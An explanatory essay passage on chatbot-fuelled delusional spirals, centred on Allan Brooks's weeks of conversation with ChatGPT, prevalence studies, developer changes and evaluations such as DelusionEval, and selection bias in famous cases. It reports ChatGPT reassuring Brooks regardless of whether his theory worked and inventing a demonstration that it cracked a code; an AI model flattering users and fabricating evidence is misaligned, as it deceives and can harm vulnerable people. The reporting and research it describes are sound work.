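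Brooks was sceptical at first. He told ChatGPT that he hadn't finished high school and asked how he could be making mathematical discoveries, and it answered encouragingly, Michigan Public (2026) reports. He kept asking whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT always reassured him, according to a summary of Hill and Freedman's *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). ChatGPT also made up a demonstration in which the theory cracked a code. Futurism reports that Brooks was sending warnings to everyone he could think of when he misspelled the theory's name, and that ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment.

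It is unclear what it would mean for ChatGPT to believe the theory. Its behaviour looks most like bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because its praise didn't depend on whether the mathematics worked. Training for human approval is a likely cause, since Wen and colleagues found that it can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. GPT-4o, the version Brooks used, had talked people out of conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments, so it wasn't simply unable to recognise nonsense.

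Brooks's mistake was understandable. He checked the claim many times, but always with the source that had made it, and each reassurance felt like new evidence. The delusion ended when he described the theory to a second source, Google's Gemini, which told him that the theory was almost certainly not real. Gemini didn't have 300 hours of enthusiastic conversation to continue, so its answer doesn't show that it was a better judge in general. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, said that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to notice that they have wandered into absurdity, according to Longreads (2025).

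The harm is real, but nobody has measured it. Brooks's health, work and family life suffered, he thought he was under surveillance, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies about a danger that didn't exist. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI and says ChatGPT destroyed his reputation. His case is unusually well documented because the whole transcript exists. The transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but the account of the damage comes largely from Brooks himself.

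### How common such delusions are

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people with experiences similar to Brooks's, about 391,000 messages in all. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was conscious. The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the average works out at about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must have contained much of the material. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o. The researchers chose these people because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

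The best evidence for that so far comes from medical records. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the files of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use, or 0.013%, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In 64% of these cases the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse, and in 21% it was the subject of the delusion. That leaves about four people whose illness the chatbot might have started.

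Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of the day, so a delusion about a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

Of the 28 chatbot cases, 24 appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had come at a steady rate, about 16 would have appeared after the release. But by then far more people were using chatbots, and doctors had heard of the problem and were more likely to ask about it, so the timing is only weak evidence against that model.

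The 0.013% rate almost certainly understates how often chatbots contribute to psychosis among these patients, because a case counted only if a clinician had written down the chatbot use. It also doesn't apply to the general public, since a man like Brooks, who held a false belief for three weeks and then lost it, might never see a psychiatrist. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that Danish researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and also linked chatbot use to worsening symptoms, but they too could find only the chatbot use that clinicians had recorded.

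Serious cases seem to be rare, and most involve people who were already ill or becoming ill. But if a chatbot led one user in 100,000 into a serious false belief, a service with 500 million users would produce 5,000 cases.

### What developers have changed

After cases like this became public, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, reorganised the team responsible for the model's behaviour and made a newer model, GPT-5, the default. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* says GPT-5 seems to handle such users better, though Steven Adler, the researcher in the title, thought much work remained. Anthropic said it was also working to discourage delusional spirals.

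Tests suggest that these changes helped but did not solve the problem. Elaine Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT with prompts that a person with psychosis might write. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, but that all three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* quotes the researchers as calling the rate unacceptable in a clinical or public health setting.

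Tests that use single prompts poorly imitate 300 hours of conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) comes closer by having newer chatbots continue 589 conversation histories, cut from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It reported in August 2026 that current chatbots still showed the behaviours associated with such spirals. The test is hard because each chatbot takes over a conversation in which another model has already misled the user. It shows that newer models often fail to bring a user out of a delusion, but it doesn't measure how often they would mislead users from the start.

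### Cases chosen because harm occurred

All four cases are famous because somebody suffered, so they are a bad guide to how dangerous poor judges of truth usually are. Suppose 1,000 scientists each hold a confident and mistaken theory about some disease. Perhaps 990 never find an audience, nine appear in the newspapers for a week and one gets the attention of a president. A historian of medical disasters will write only about the last one, who will seem irresistibly persuasive. To know how big the risk was, the historian would have to count the other 999 too.

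A collection of disasters also leaves out people who defied the consensus as confidently as Duesberg did and were right. In the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren insisted that a bacterium caused most of them, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Someone who had studied only the failures might conclude that such scientists are always wrong, and would have dismissed Marshall and Warren.

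Selection also works in the other direction, because harm that nobody notices never becomes a case history. Clark's convictions might still stand if her husband and others hadn't kept looking until they found the laboratory results in hospital records. Nobody knows how many other convictions rest on similar undiscovered mistakes.

None of these persuaders did the damage alone. Meadow needed a court that let him testify about statistics, and Wakefield needed a journal and many newspapers to publish his claims. ChatGPT reached Brooks because a company had released it to the public before finding out what it would do in a conversation as long as his. Duesberg's case allows a rough comparison between two countries. He made much the same claims in the United States for more than a decade before Mbeki took them up. Some Americans may have refused treatment because of him, but the authorities kept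 approving the drugs and doctors kept prescribing them. In South Africa, Mbeki had the power as president to stop the supply.
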